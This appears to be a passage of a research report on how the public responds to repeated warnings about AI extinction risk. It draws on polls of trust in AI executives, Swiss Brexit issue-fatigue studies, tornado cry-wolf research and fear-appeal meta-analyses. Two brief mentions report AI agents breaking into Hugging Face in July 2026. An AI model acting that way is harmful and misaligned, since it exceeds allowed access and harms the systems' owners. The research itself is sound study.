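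Distrust of a speaker may also fade sooner than the memory of what he said. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and attributed them to either trusted or distrusted sources. One article, about atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed about 23% of opinions and the distrusted ones about 7%, but four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The students seemed to remember the claims but no longer connect them with their sources. Later researchers reproduced this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. If it applied to AI, readers who dismissed an executive's warning that AI could destroy humanity might remember the warning weeks later without connecting it to the executive they distrusted.

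### Experiments that change the speaker

A proper test would give people the same warning about AI and change only the name on it. Existing experiments come close but don't quite do this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, some AI experts read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others read one by the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each man wrote his own text, so any difference in effect could come from the argument or from the author.

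*Paper Summary*, which describes a study of 500 American and Dutch participants, has the same problem. Its materials included a video of Elon Musk giving a "last warning", a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and a Salon article about why society entrusts AI to technology executives. The share of participants who became more aware of the danger ranged from 26% to 64% across the items. But only about 50 people saw each item, so the margin of error was roughly 14 points, and the items differed in length and format as well as speaker.

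*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used a design that could test trust in executives, but it studied AI authorship instead. Participants read identical arguments for a policy, such as one on geoengineering, and were told that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written them, or were told nothing about the author. The label made no detectable difference to how far they changed their minds. This suggests that an argument can persuade readers whoever makes it, though neither label implied that the author had a commercial interest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied whether governments or private firms developed a proposed set of AI rules. It measured whom people want to write the rules, and they could reject a company's rules while believing its warnings.

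In the focus groups described earlier, liberals found the worries of AI company heads fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is the most direct hint about whether people trust these executives, but participants didn't hear the same worries from anyone else, so it is unclear whether conservatives distrusted the executives or rejected the idea of catastrophe.

### Distrusting the leaders and fearing the product

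Polls show that Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust.

| Poll | Whom it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | US voters | 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves |
| Gallup, 2026 | US adults | 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly |
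| CNBC/Generation Lab, 2026 | Americans aged 18 to 34 | 65% to 81% distrusted each of nine technology leaders on AI |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |

The first figure, relayed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, shows that distrust was already widespread a few months after the first big wave of warnings. It doesn't show that trust has risen since, because the questions differ. People may trust someone in general without wanting him to regulate himself.

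Giving warnings doesn't seem to have earned Amodei much trust. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that about 76% of young adults in the CNBC poll did not trust him to act responsibly on AI, compared with roughly 70% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is much more optimistic about the technology. Many respondents may have known little about Amodei and treated him as just another technology executive. He has said that AI faces "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

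In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two majorities have to overlap:

Smallest possible overlap = 74% + 73% − 100% = 47%

At least 47% of Americans therefore both distrusted the leaders and were concerned about survival. That minimum is nearly two-thirds of everyone who distrusted the leaders.

This combination makes sense, because someone who thinks a chemical company is dishonest will probably worry more about living beside its factory. Bender and colleagues distrust what AI companies say their products can do, which gives them a reason to be calmer, but many other people seem to doubt that the companies will be careful, which is a reason to be more afraid. Quinnipiac's question about trust covers both attitudes, so it can't show how many people disbelieve the warnings.

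Other answers suggest that the second attitude is common. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. People who thought the dangers were invented would have less reason to worry about this. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, although most respondents had heard that AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Distrust of the companies evidently didn't make most people reject an idea the companies supported. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in AI companies and perceived risk as separate influences on whether people want to slow AI down.

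People who reject the warnings often give reasons that have little to do with the speaker. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. When it asked people who disagreed to explain why, some said other problems were more pressing, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control. These answers may be incomplete, since people don't always know why they believe something, and someone who distrusts a speaker may just say the claim is false.

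### Whether distrust could explain the dip in concern

Gallup's polling does not support the idea that distrust caused the dip in concern about extinction in YouGov's polls in the winter of 2024–25. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 31%, and then slipped to 27%. Concern about extinction fell while trust was rising, and had recovered by the time trust slipped. This evidence is indirect, because Gallup asked about businesses in general rather than AI executives.

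Young adults are a possible exception. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Their concern about extinction was also much lower in 2026 than in 2023, so some of them may now see the warnings as marketing. But nobody asked the same young people what they thought of the executives' motives.

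## What studies of long-running news stories show about audience fatigue

Communication researchers have studied audience fatigue with stories that stayed in the news for months. Their best evidence comes from Switzerland in spring 2019, when outlets there were covering Britain's repeated delays in leaving the European Union. None of these studies is about AI, so they can show how fatigue works but not how many people are tired of hearing about the risk of extinction.

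### What counts as issue fatigue

Gurr, Schumann and Metag (2022), in *Negative effects of long-lasting media attention to public issues on recipients*, trace issue fatigue to weeks or months of intensive coverage and divide it into three parts. People become less motivated to think and learn about the issue, they feel they are getting too much information about it, and they grow bored, annoyed or angry. All three parts must be present to some degree, so a reader who finds stories about AI doom boring but doesn't feel overloaded by them doesn't have issue fatigue.

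Issue fatigue differs from general news avoidance because it affects people who follow the news. Someone who avoids all news never sees enough of one story to tire of it. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Issue Fatigue*, Gurr (2021) cites a 2019 Reuters Institute survey in which 28% of respondents thought there was too much news and felt worn out by it. That figure doesn't show which stories wore them out, but the institute linked a rise in news avoidance in Britain to boredom, anger and sadness about Brexit.

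Compassion fatigue is emotional burnout or numbness towards social problems such as homelessness and AIDS. It requires someone to feel sorry for. A reader could develop it from stories about people who had lost their jobs to AI, but the idea fits warnings of extinction poorly because extinction from AI has no victims yet.

Researchers disagree about what else belongs in the definition. Metag and Arlt, in *Das Konstrukt Themenverdrossenheit und seine Messung* (2016), tested a scale on 500 Germans who answered questions about refugees. The scale counts a low opinion of the coverage, including a feeling that it is manipulative, as part of fatigue, while Gurr and her co-authors treat it as a possible cause. Schumann (2018), in *Is Topic Fatigue an International Problem?*, requires only annoyance and a wish not to see or hear any more about the topic. In a study of AI news, a reader who skips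 stories about extinction because she thinks they are advertising would look partly fatigued on Metag and Arlt's scale, though her complaint is distrust.

### Most people can name a topic they are sick of

The earliest of these studies, Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling's *„Ich will davon nichts mehr sehen und hören!“* ("I don't want to see or hear any more about it!", 2014), began with television. It describes interviews with 13 Germans in the summer of 2011. All 13 could immediately name a topic they were fed up with, and several mentioned the Fukushima nuclear disaster or the euro crisis. A 75-year-old man put up with such reports but wished for something more cheerful, while a 46-year-old changed the channel.

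They gave opposite reasons. One woman said reports on food scandals left her thoroughly unsettled. Another was tired of financial news because it covered the markets rather than what ordinary people had to fear. People can apparently tire of a subject because it frightens them or because it seems irrelevant to them.

In a follow-up survey of 366 people, Kuhlmann and colleagues found that a majority could name a news topic they no longer wanted to hear about. This shows that the experience is common, but the question was easy to say yes to because a single topic was enough. The result doesn't show that most people are tired of any particular story.

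Schumann (2022), in *When News Topics Annoy*, shows that fatigue depends on the topic and that a grim story can run for years without annoying many people. In April 2017, she and her students asked 227 people in Germany, Mexico and Pakistan to name topics that had tired them, and 82% named at least one. Donald Trump came up 52 times, and the war in Syria, then six years old, only five. A further 481 people rated their annoyance with both topics on a five-point scale, averaging 3.1 for Trump and 1.8 for Syria. These people were mostly young and highly educated, and the students found them through personal contacts, mailing lists and Facebook, so the figures don't describe whole countries. The gap between the two topics is more informative, because the same people rated both.

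Tired people also behaved differently. One group was annoyed and resigned, and suspected a hidden motive behind the heavy coverage. They avoided the topic in traditional media but looked for other views of it elsewhere. Another group, found only among people tired of Trump news, was also angry, sad and bored, and tended to complain on social media. If readers of AI news are similar, a newspaper whose extinction stories lose clicks may be losing some of them to blogs and video channels on the same subject.

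### Six weeks of Brexit diaries

Surveys like these ask people to remember how they became tired. Gurr and Metag tried to observe fatigue as it developed in *Fatigued by Ongoing News Issues?* (2021). On three evenings a week from 24 April to 7 June 2019, 35 Swiss adults filled in an online diary about what they had seen about Brexit and how they felt about it. Gurr and Metag then chose 18 people whose entries showed signs of fatigue and interviewed them. Because they were selected this way, the interviews help explain what fatigue is like but not how common it was.

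The most common complaint was that nothing new ever happened. One man called Brexit an "endless loop", and another wrote that it was "as if a rotating record has been put on." Many blamed politicians for repeating the same arguments without finding a solution. Some blamed news outlets for reporting every day when there was nothing to report. Others accepted that journalists had only a stalemate to cover.

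The diarists grew tired partly because the reports told them too little. They found the coverage superficial and too focused on Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, and one woman said it lacked a real debate about the pros and cons. Some people who were very interested in Brexit sometimes thought they weren't getting enough news about it, while others found the reports too complicated to follow.

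Fatigue did not build up steadily across the group. Most diarists recorded a worse opinion of Brexit on several days, but some showed no change in six weeks. About a quarter began with a good opinion of the coverage and ended with a bad one.

The diarists also had a strict idea of what counted as new. On 7 June, the day May resigned, a 72-year-old woman wrote that this "was actually known days ago," though an editor would have considered a prime minister's resignation major news.

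When the diarists avoided the subject, they usually did so after a report had started. They skimmed or thought about something else, and one man took out his phone when the television news turned to Brexit. A publisher counting page views would record many of these people as readers.

### Whether tired people avoid the story

The diaries can't show whether fatigue causes avoidance, because 35 people are too few and Gurr and Metag chose them partly for their exposure to Brexit news. For *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News* (2021), Gurr and Metag surveyed 1,338 Swiss adults in April 2019, 985 of them again in May, and 800 a third time around the start of June.

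They measured fatigue with nine statements, such as "This issue gets on my nerves" and "I feel overloaded by the amount of news on this issue", which people rated from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). They also asked how often in the past week people had avoided discussing Brexit, skipped reports on it, or stopped paying attention to a report partway through.

The analysis compares each person's answers across interviews, so constant boredom with politics can't explain the result. The table shows how much avoidance rose, on a five-point scale, when a person's fatigue rose by one point.

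| Kind of avoidance | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Not selecting reports on Brexit | +0.28 | 0.06 |
| Tuning out or stopping during a report | +0.21 | 0.06 |
| Avoiding conversations about Brexit | +0.11 | 0.07 |

The first two results are clearly larger than chance would explain, but modest. Changes in fatigue and four other attitudes together accounted for less than 5% of the changes in how often people skipped Brexit reports. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because people who dropped out after the first interview had been more tired of Brexit than those who stayed.

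The direction of the effect is less certain than the researchers suggest, because they measured fatigue and avoidance in the same interviews. A person who stopped following Brexit in early May might have lost interest as a result. Avoidance could then have raised her fatigue score, since three of the nine statements are about how closely she follows the issue and how much she wants to know.

People who were tired of Brexit did not clearly avoid talking about it. Gurr and Metag suggest that these people may have used conversations to complain or to catch up on news they had skipped. The researchers measured this avoidance with only one question, and an effect as large as 0.24 would still fit the data. If AI is similar, a drop in conversation about it is weak evidence that people are tired of the subject.

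### What made people more tired

To find out which kinds of coverage cause fatigue, Gurr and Metag (2023), in *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?*, combined the panel survey with a content analysis of the news its participants used. Five coders read or watched 1,275 reports that mentioned Brexit in the headline or opening. The reports were in German, French and Italian, and came from 36 Swiss outlets between 25 March and 28 May 2019.

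The coders gave each report a score for several characteristics. On novelty, for example, a report scored −1 if it gave new information and +1 if it repeated what was already known. Gurr and Metag then estimated how much of each characteristic a person had met:

Exposure to repetition = sum over all outlets of (average repetition score of the outlet's reports × share of its editions the person used)

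They could do this for 636 people who had answered all three surveys and used at least one of the outlets. For each characteristic, they tested whether exposure to it predicted fatigue at the next survey, controlling for fatigue at the previous survey, age, sex and education. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant ones.

| Characteristic of the coverage | Average score of a report | Effect on fatigue |
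|---|---|---|
| Repeated rather than new information | −0.80 | +0.04* |
| Focus on political strategy rather than substance | −0.70 | +0.04* |
| Complexity | −0.62 | +0.04* |
| Focus on individual politicians | −0.47 | +0.03 |
| Sensationalism | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Negative tone | +0.33 | −0.01 |
| Conflict | +0.58 | −0.04 |
| Number of reports | – | −0.05 |

According to Gurr and Metag, repetition, strategy and complexity made people more tired, but the number of reports and sensational or negative coverage did not. They had expected all of these to matter. They think bad news and conflict may hold people's attention, which would offset any tiredness they cause.

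The three significant effects are tiny. Fatigue had a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so an effect of 0.04 is about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. By far the best predictor of a person's fatigue was her own fatigue a few weeks earlier, with a coefficient of 0.78. If that carry-over were entirely due to earlier coverage, the effect of constant repetition would build up over time:

Long-run effect = 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.15 points

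Errors in coding the reports and in people's memory of what they had read probably made the estimates too small, but even an effect several times larger would leave most fatigue unexplained.

The scoring also allows a different explanation. Most reports contained new information, so the average repetition score was negative. The scores were evidently summed across outlets, because the published average of about −2 is below the lowest score a single report could get. If one person reads one newspaper every day and another reads four, and each paper averages −0.8, their totals are −0.8 and −3.2. The first person is then counted as having met more repetition, although both read the same mix of old and new information.

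The same problem affects complexity and strategy, which also have strongly negative averages. In the table, the effects fall almost in step as the average scores rise. Whatever the reports were like, we would expect this if people who followed less Brexit news became slightly more tired of it, or if tired people had already cut back. Gurr and Metag tested each characteristic in a separate model because the measures were so closely related, so none of the models isolates the effect of repetition among people who saw the same number of reports.

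The better evidence about repetition therefore comes from the diaries and interviews, where people repeatedly complained about it. These complaints can't show how large the effect is, and people may be wrong about what tires them.

The finding about the number of reports also has problems, because the researchers didn't count what people saw on social media or heard from friends, and some participants may have tired of Brexit long before 2019. But one comparison supports it. In the 17 days before the first survey, the average participant's usual outlets offered about 2.7 Brexit reports a day, adjusted for how often they used those outlets. In the four weeks before the second survey, the figure was about 0.6, yet average fatigue barely changed, from 2.78 to 2.76. Either fatigue lasts more than a few weeks after coverage drops, or it depends on something other than recent coverage.

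These averages are also below the midpoint of the scale. Even in the spring of 2019, an unusually intense period for Brexit news, the typical participant leaned towards disagreeing that they were tired of it.

The diaries and the two larger panel analyses are not independent, because both analyses use the same survey and the diarists came from its first wave.

### A recycled figure and a story with new facts

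If repetition tires people more than volume does, a rewritten survey result will tire them more than a report of a new event. Someone who opened a third version of the story about the Yale poll would have learned almost nothing, but the July 2026 reports that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face gave her new information. Counting each of these as one story about the dangers of AI would miss that difference.

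A single article can also mix the two. News writers often repeat earlier developments for readers who missed them, as The Straits Times did when it included Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate in a story about a new poll. The estimate repeats what regular readers already know, but it may be the most important fact in the article for someone new to the subject.

Gurr, Schumann and Metag advise journalists to repeat less background and to leave longer gaps between reports. The diarists' comments fit the advice about background, but there is less support for longer gaps, since neither the number of reports nor the steep fall in coverage that April had a detectable effect on fatigue.

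The result on strategy coverage could also apply to AI. In political news, this coverage is about who is winning and what tactics they are using. The nearest equivalent in AI news is a story about whether an executive's warning will impress investors or hurt a rival. Such stories help readers judge the speaker but contain little about the danger, and reading many of them might be as tiring as reading the warnings themselves.

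Whether a story seems new depends on the reader, however. By September 2026 several people had already resigned from AI companies over safety concerns, and someone who had followed those resignations might have reacted to Jacob Coxon's as the diarist did to Theresa May's. The enormous response to his suggests that it was new to many people, perhaps because they had missed the earlier ones.

### Whether tired people think the problem less serious

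Research on audience fatigue mostly covers annoyance and avoidance, and the theory doesn't settle whether people who tire of an issue also come to think it matters less. According to Gurr and her co-authors, people can lose motivation to engage with an issue while still finding it just as relevant. They also think that people usually have to find an issue at least somewhat relevant to tire of it, unless they keep coming across it by accident.

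The Swiss panel included two statements about importance, "I personally think that this issue is important" and "This issue is important to Switzerland". Average agreement was 3.51 in the first survey and 3.47 in the other two. Because average fatigue was also flat, these figures can't show what happens to perceived importance when fatigue rises. Gurr and Metag used perceived importance only to help explain avoidance and did not report whether fatigue changed it.

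A few comments in the interviews suggest that fatigue can also reduce people's concern about the issue itself. A Turkish student told Schumann that after months of news about the attempted military coup of 2016, "In the end, I didn't even care." But the student described a country where every outlet covered that one subject day and night. A student from Colombia felt resigned, which is different from indifference because people can give up on a problem they still think is terrible.

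Coverage of extinction from AI has been much less frequent, at least until September 2026. The Swiss outlets published an average of about 35 Brexit reports each in nine weeks. In the 27-country study of AI harms, existential risk appeared in roughly 35 articles a month from all the outlets combined. Multiplying that by four, to allow for articles the researchers could not retrieve, would still give very few per outlet. Most readers probably didn't see enough such stories in those years to develop issue fatigue with extinction in particular.

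Audiences could more easily have tired of AI as a whole than of warnings about extinction. Gurr and her co-authors point out that people can become fatigued with a broad issue, such as the coronavirus, or with one part of it, such as school closures. A reader who is sick of chatbots, share prices and data centres might skip an article about extinction because it has "AI" in the headline. Her fatigue would then have little to do with repeated warnings, but pollsters who asked only whether she was tired of AI news could not tell what had caused it.

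Gurr and Metag's existing data could at least settle the question for Brexit by showing whether people whose fatigue rose between surveys also came to think Brexit less important. A researcher would need to leave out the three statements about involvement, one of which is about whether it is important to know all the arguments, because they overlap with importance by design. If importance fell as annoyance and overload rose, that would be the first real support from a panel for the popular idea that tired audiences stop caring. If importance held steady, that would suggest people can be tired of hearing about an issue and still want it solved.

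## What repeated warnings do to belief and worry about other dangers

The Swiss studies of Brexit news left open whether people who tire of an issue also come to care less about it. Research on other subjects comes closer to answering that question. Psychologists sent people the same headlines about scandals for two weeks to test how repetition affects belief and feeling. Other researchers have studied how people respond to tornado warnings that usually turn out to be false, and whether frightening people about climate change or disease gets them to act.

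### The same headline sixteen times

The closest study to a test of repeated doom headlines is about corporate wrongdoing. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted Americans five headlines a day for 15 days and paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting each one was. Eight of the headlines described invented wrongdoings, such as someone slapping a crying baby. The researchers repeated some of these more than others, so by the final survey on day 16 people had seen two of them only twice and another two 16 times.

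The 607 people who completed the survey rated these eight headlines and eight they had never seen on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the repeated headlines as more truthful than the new ones (51.1 compared with 47.3), but the wrongdoing in them as slightly less unethical (79.4 compared with 80.9).

The higher truth rating is the illusory truth effect. Psychologists usually explain it as people mistaking the ease of taking in a familiar sentence for a sign of truth. It occurs with false statements as well as true ones, and all 16 headlines in the survey were false. The more lenient moral judgment seems to come mostly from habituation. People felt less angry about wrongdoings they had read about before, which accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. They also found those wrongdoings less unusual, which accounted for a smaller part.

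Each extra repetition mattered less than the one before:

Change in rating = b × ln(number of times seen)

Here b is about −0.80 for how unethical the act seemed and +1.49 for how true the headline seemed. Seeing a headline 16 times instead of once therefore made the act seem about 2 points less unethical and the headline about 4 points truer. Going from 15 times to 16 made almost no difference.

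Worry about a danger depends on both belief and feeling, so repeated warnings could raise or lower it. Suppose a reader's worry is the probability she gives to a catastrophe multiplied by how much the thought of it upsets her. If repeated headlines raise her probability from 10% to 11% but make the thought 15% less upsetting, her worry falls by 6.5%. If the thought becomes only 5% less upsetting, her worry rises by 4.5%. A poll that asked only how likely she thought the catastrophe was would show an increase in both cases.

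Under the formula, going from one headline to ten has as much effect as going from ten to a hundred. If doom headlines work the same way, regular readers would have lost most of their initial shock in the first months of 2023. Habituation is therefore a poor explanation for the further fall in concern that YouGov measured between November 2023 and December 2024, unless many people only began to notice the warnings during that period. Feelings can return after a break, or when people encounter the subject in a new setting, which could help explain the later recovery in concern.

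These effects are small, and even after many repetitions people still thought the wrongdoings were very unethical. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, reports seven laboratory experiments with 3,301 participants. In those that used similar headlines, ratings fell by about 3 points, twice as much as in the texting study. People in the laboratory rated the headlines minutes after reading them, while in daily life they had distractions and at least a day to recover.

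A bigger problem is that anger at a company is different from dread of a disaster. The participants judged something that had supposedly happened, while a headline about extinction is a forecast. Pillai and colleagues also repeated identical sentences, whereas news outlets reword each other's stories. The researchers expect people to habituate to a wrongdoing even when the wording changes, but they haven't tested this.

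In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a hint that higher truth ratings went with slightly more lenient judgments of wrongdoing. The two effects may therefore not offset each other, as they would if people were angrier about wrongdoing they believed was real. The researchers suggest that people excuse real wrongdoing so they can keep believing that the world is fair. The link was too weak to be sure of, and the explanation may not apply to AI risk, since it is hard to see how readers would excuse human extinction.

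### When the tornado does not come

Repetition makes a headline more familiar whether or not it is true. The cry-wolf effect depends on people noticing that a warning was false. Tornado forecasters have long worried about the cry-wolf effect because they have to warn people before they can be sure.

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The researchers surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' false alarm records. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took protective action.

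Part of the reason may be that residents didn't know how often the warnings were wrong. They overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Someone who shelters in a basement for half an hour may never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

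In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, however, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States using casualty records from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes caused more casualties in places with higher false-alarm rates. Deaths and injuries are a better measure than people's survey answers about their own behaviour, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that a statistical model can't fully account for.

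Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze, with advice from a computer. In one version, the computer recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). In a more cautious version, it recommended salting 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). The cautious version gave two more correct warnings and nine more false ones. Participants trusted it less and were less likely to follow its advice, though the effect was moderate.

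The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act early (the cry-wolf effect), and that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open about their warnings. These studies may disagree because participants in the road-salting experiment could learn from their results, while residents of tornado country mostly seemed not to know how accurate their warnings were.

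### Whether a forecast of extinction can fail

A tornado warning covers a named place and a period of perhaps an hour, after which everyone could in principle know whether it was right. The Yale executives' two dates are June 2028 and June 2033. If humanity survives past June 2033, many people will probably say the executives were wrong.

That depends on which version of the claim they remember. Egan's "has the potential to" could be wrong if AI in 2028 were plainly too weak to destroy humanity, but humanity's survival alone wouldn't refute it. Survival would, however, prove the Express Tribune's "will" false. Writers who strengthened the claim to make a better headline also made it easier to discredit. Only about ten executives gave the five-year answer, so a 2028 story saying that 42% of CEOs had been proved wrong would be mistaken.

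Even a forecast with a number attached loses little credibility when nothing happens. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to trust two experts, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives her new degree of trust in the more worried expert:

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

Her trust should fall only from 50% to 47%, because both experts thought survival was most likely. If the worried expert had said extinction was certain, her trust should fall to zero.

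Few people do this calculation, and an informal count of past warnings will mislead them. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, so residents sometimes see one confirmed. Nobody would survive to see an extinction warning confirmed, so the record of past warnings would look the same whether the danger had been tiny or quite large.

Some warnings from late 2026 will allow an earlier test of the cry-wolf effect than the Yale figure. Paul Christiano's period of six months and Eli Lifland's of three to twelve months both end by late 2027. Neither said disaster was certain, but readers who remember the periods and forget the hedging may decide the researchers cried wolf. A pollster could ask people before and after those periods end how much they trust such researchers.

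Smaller incidents make it harder to tell whether a warning about AI was false. People may not regard a tornado warning as false if the storm hits the next town, and the attack on Hugging Face could count as a similar near miss. If governments acted on a warning, for example by slowing AI development, and no disaster followed, nobody could easily tell whether the warning had been false or the action had worked.

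### Climate change after decades of warnings

Climate change is the usual example of frightening news wearing out the public, which commentators call "apocalypse fatigue". The idea combines at least two claims. One is that people have heard about climate change so often that they no longer believe it is serious. Another is that they still believe it is serious but feel too hopeless to act.

The claim that repeated warnings weaken belief in a danger doesn't fit recent surveys well. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) surveyed 59,440 people in 63 countries in 2022 and 2023. Average belief in climate change, based on statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", was about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, and average support for climate policies was about 72. Many participants came from online panels and don't perfectly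 represent their countries, and a single survey can't show whether belief used to be higher. But decades of warnings have clearly not made most people dismiss the danger.

A different explanation for falling concern is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, so concern about one danger falls when another becomes more prominent. Earlier researchers used it to explain why concern about climate change fell during the 2008 recession. It is a version of displacement, in which concern can fall even if nobody is tired of the subject.

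The pandemic was a severe test of this idea. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when Britain had been in lockdown for about three months. On three of the four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans.

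The researchers also asked which was the bigger threat to the future.

| Threat to the future of | Climate change | COVID-19 | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Europe | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| The world | 55% | 33% | 12% |

Attention to climate change, however, fell by more than half on Twitter. Evensen and colleagues searched almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The people in the survey had mostly not changed their minds, so the Twitter data alone could have misled someone about Britain's interest in climate change.

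The survey also asked whether the media were often too alarmist about issues like climate change. Agreement fell slightly over 14 months that included the youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If people had been growing tired of alarming coverage, agreement should have risen.

This is good evidence that attention can collapse without belief falling too, but it has limits. The questions were mostly about how serious and how real the problem was, and the researchers suggest that future studies also measure feelings. People could have kept thinking climate change was serious while worrying about it less. The strikes and fires might also have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Fourteen months is too short to show whether people tire of a subject over decades.

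Other studies disagree about the finite pool of worry. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and that it falls during armed conflicts, but describes the research as mixed overall. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the studies of the 2008 recession. AI probably hasn't become one. Almost a fifth of Americans told YouGov in April 2026 that they weren't sure whether they were concerned about extinction from AI, and a war or an election should displace such unsettled opinions more easily.

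### A message that people shared but did not act on

The 63-country study most directly tested the claim that frightening messages leave people too hopeless to act. Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

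Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed, and planted 333,333 trees in total. The task required people to give up time for the climate rather than just say they cared about it.

The doom message increased people's willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. Even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change became more willing. But people who read the message completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. Among those who started with low or moderate belief, the message also reduced support for climate policies.

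The researchers consider whether messages of doom reduced tree planting by making people despair. The exercises that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, so participants may instead have lost patience with the survey. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other exercises seemed to increase tree planting, but some negative effects remained. About half of the participants completed all eight pages of the task, so it couldn't measure any further enthusiasm among them.

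The result on sharing is easier to apply to AI news. A frightening message can be very effective at getting people to share it without getting them to make any more effort than a page of fiction would. This is a reason not to treat the enormous reach of Jacob Coxon's post as a sign that people would do much about the danger. But participants read the message only once, so the study did not test whether a tenth doom message would be less effective than the first.

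### Whether frightening people works

Health researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, although many people assume that such messages backfire when they are too frightening. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a typical person who received the frightening message ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

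The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The studies that compared several levels of fear didn't support theories that people shut out a very frightening message, making it less effective than a moderately frightening one. The researchers also tested predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, which 89 of the samples had used, and none of the predictions held. Trippenbach and colleagues had offered that theory as one reason why extinction messages did badly in their test, so the explanation looks weaker, even if the result stands.

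Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change, such as exercising regularly. They also worked better with an "efficacy statement", an assurance that the recommended action works or that people can do it.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to separate the effects of these two kinds of reassurance. They analysed 158 comparisons, many of which Tannenbaum and colleagues had also used, so the two reviews are not independent. Fear appeals that said the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it worked. Telling people they were capable of carrying it out made no clear difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without). Only one experiment had varied the two statements separately,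 so this conclusion rests mainly on comparing different studies.

Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect (0.23). So a frightening newspaper story without a hopeful ending probably won't make readers less concerned, though it may do less to make them act.

The effect also varied a great deal with the subject.

| Subject of the message | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.55 |
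| Vaccines, other diseases and weight | 0.52 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.32 |
| Smoking | 0.27 |
| Driving | 0.13 |
| Dental hygiene | 0.10 |
| Environment and society | 0.06 |

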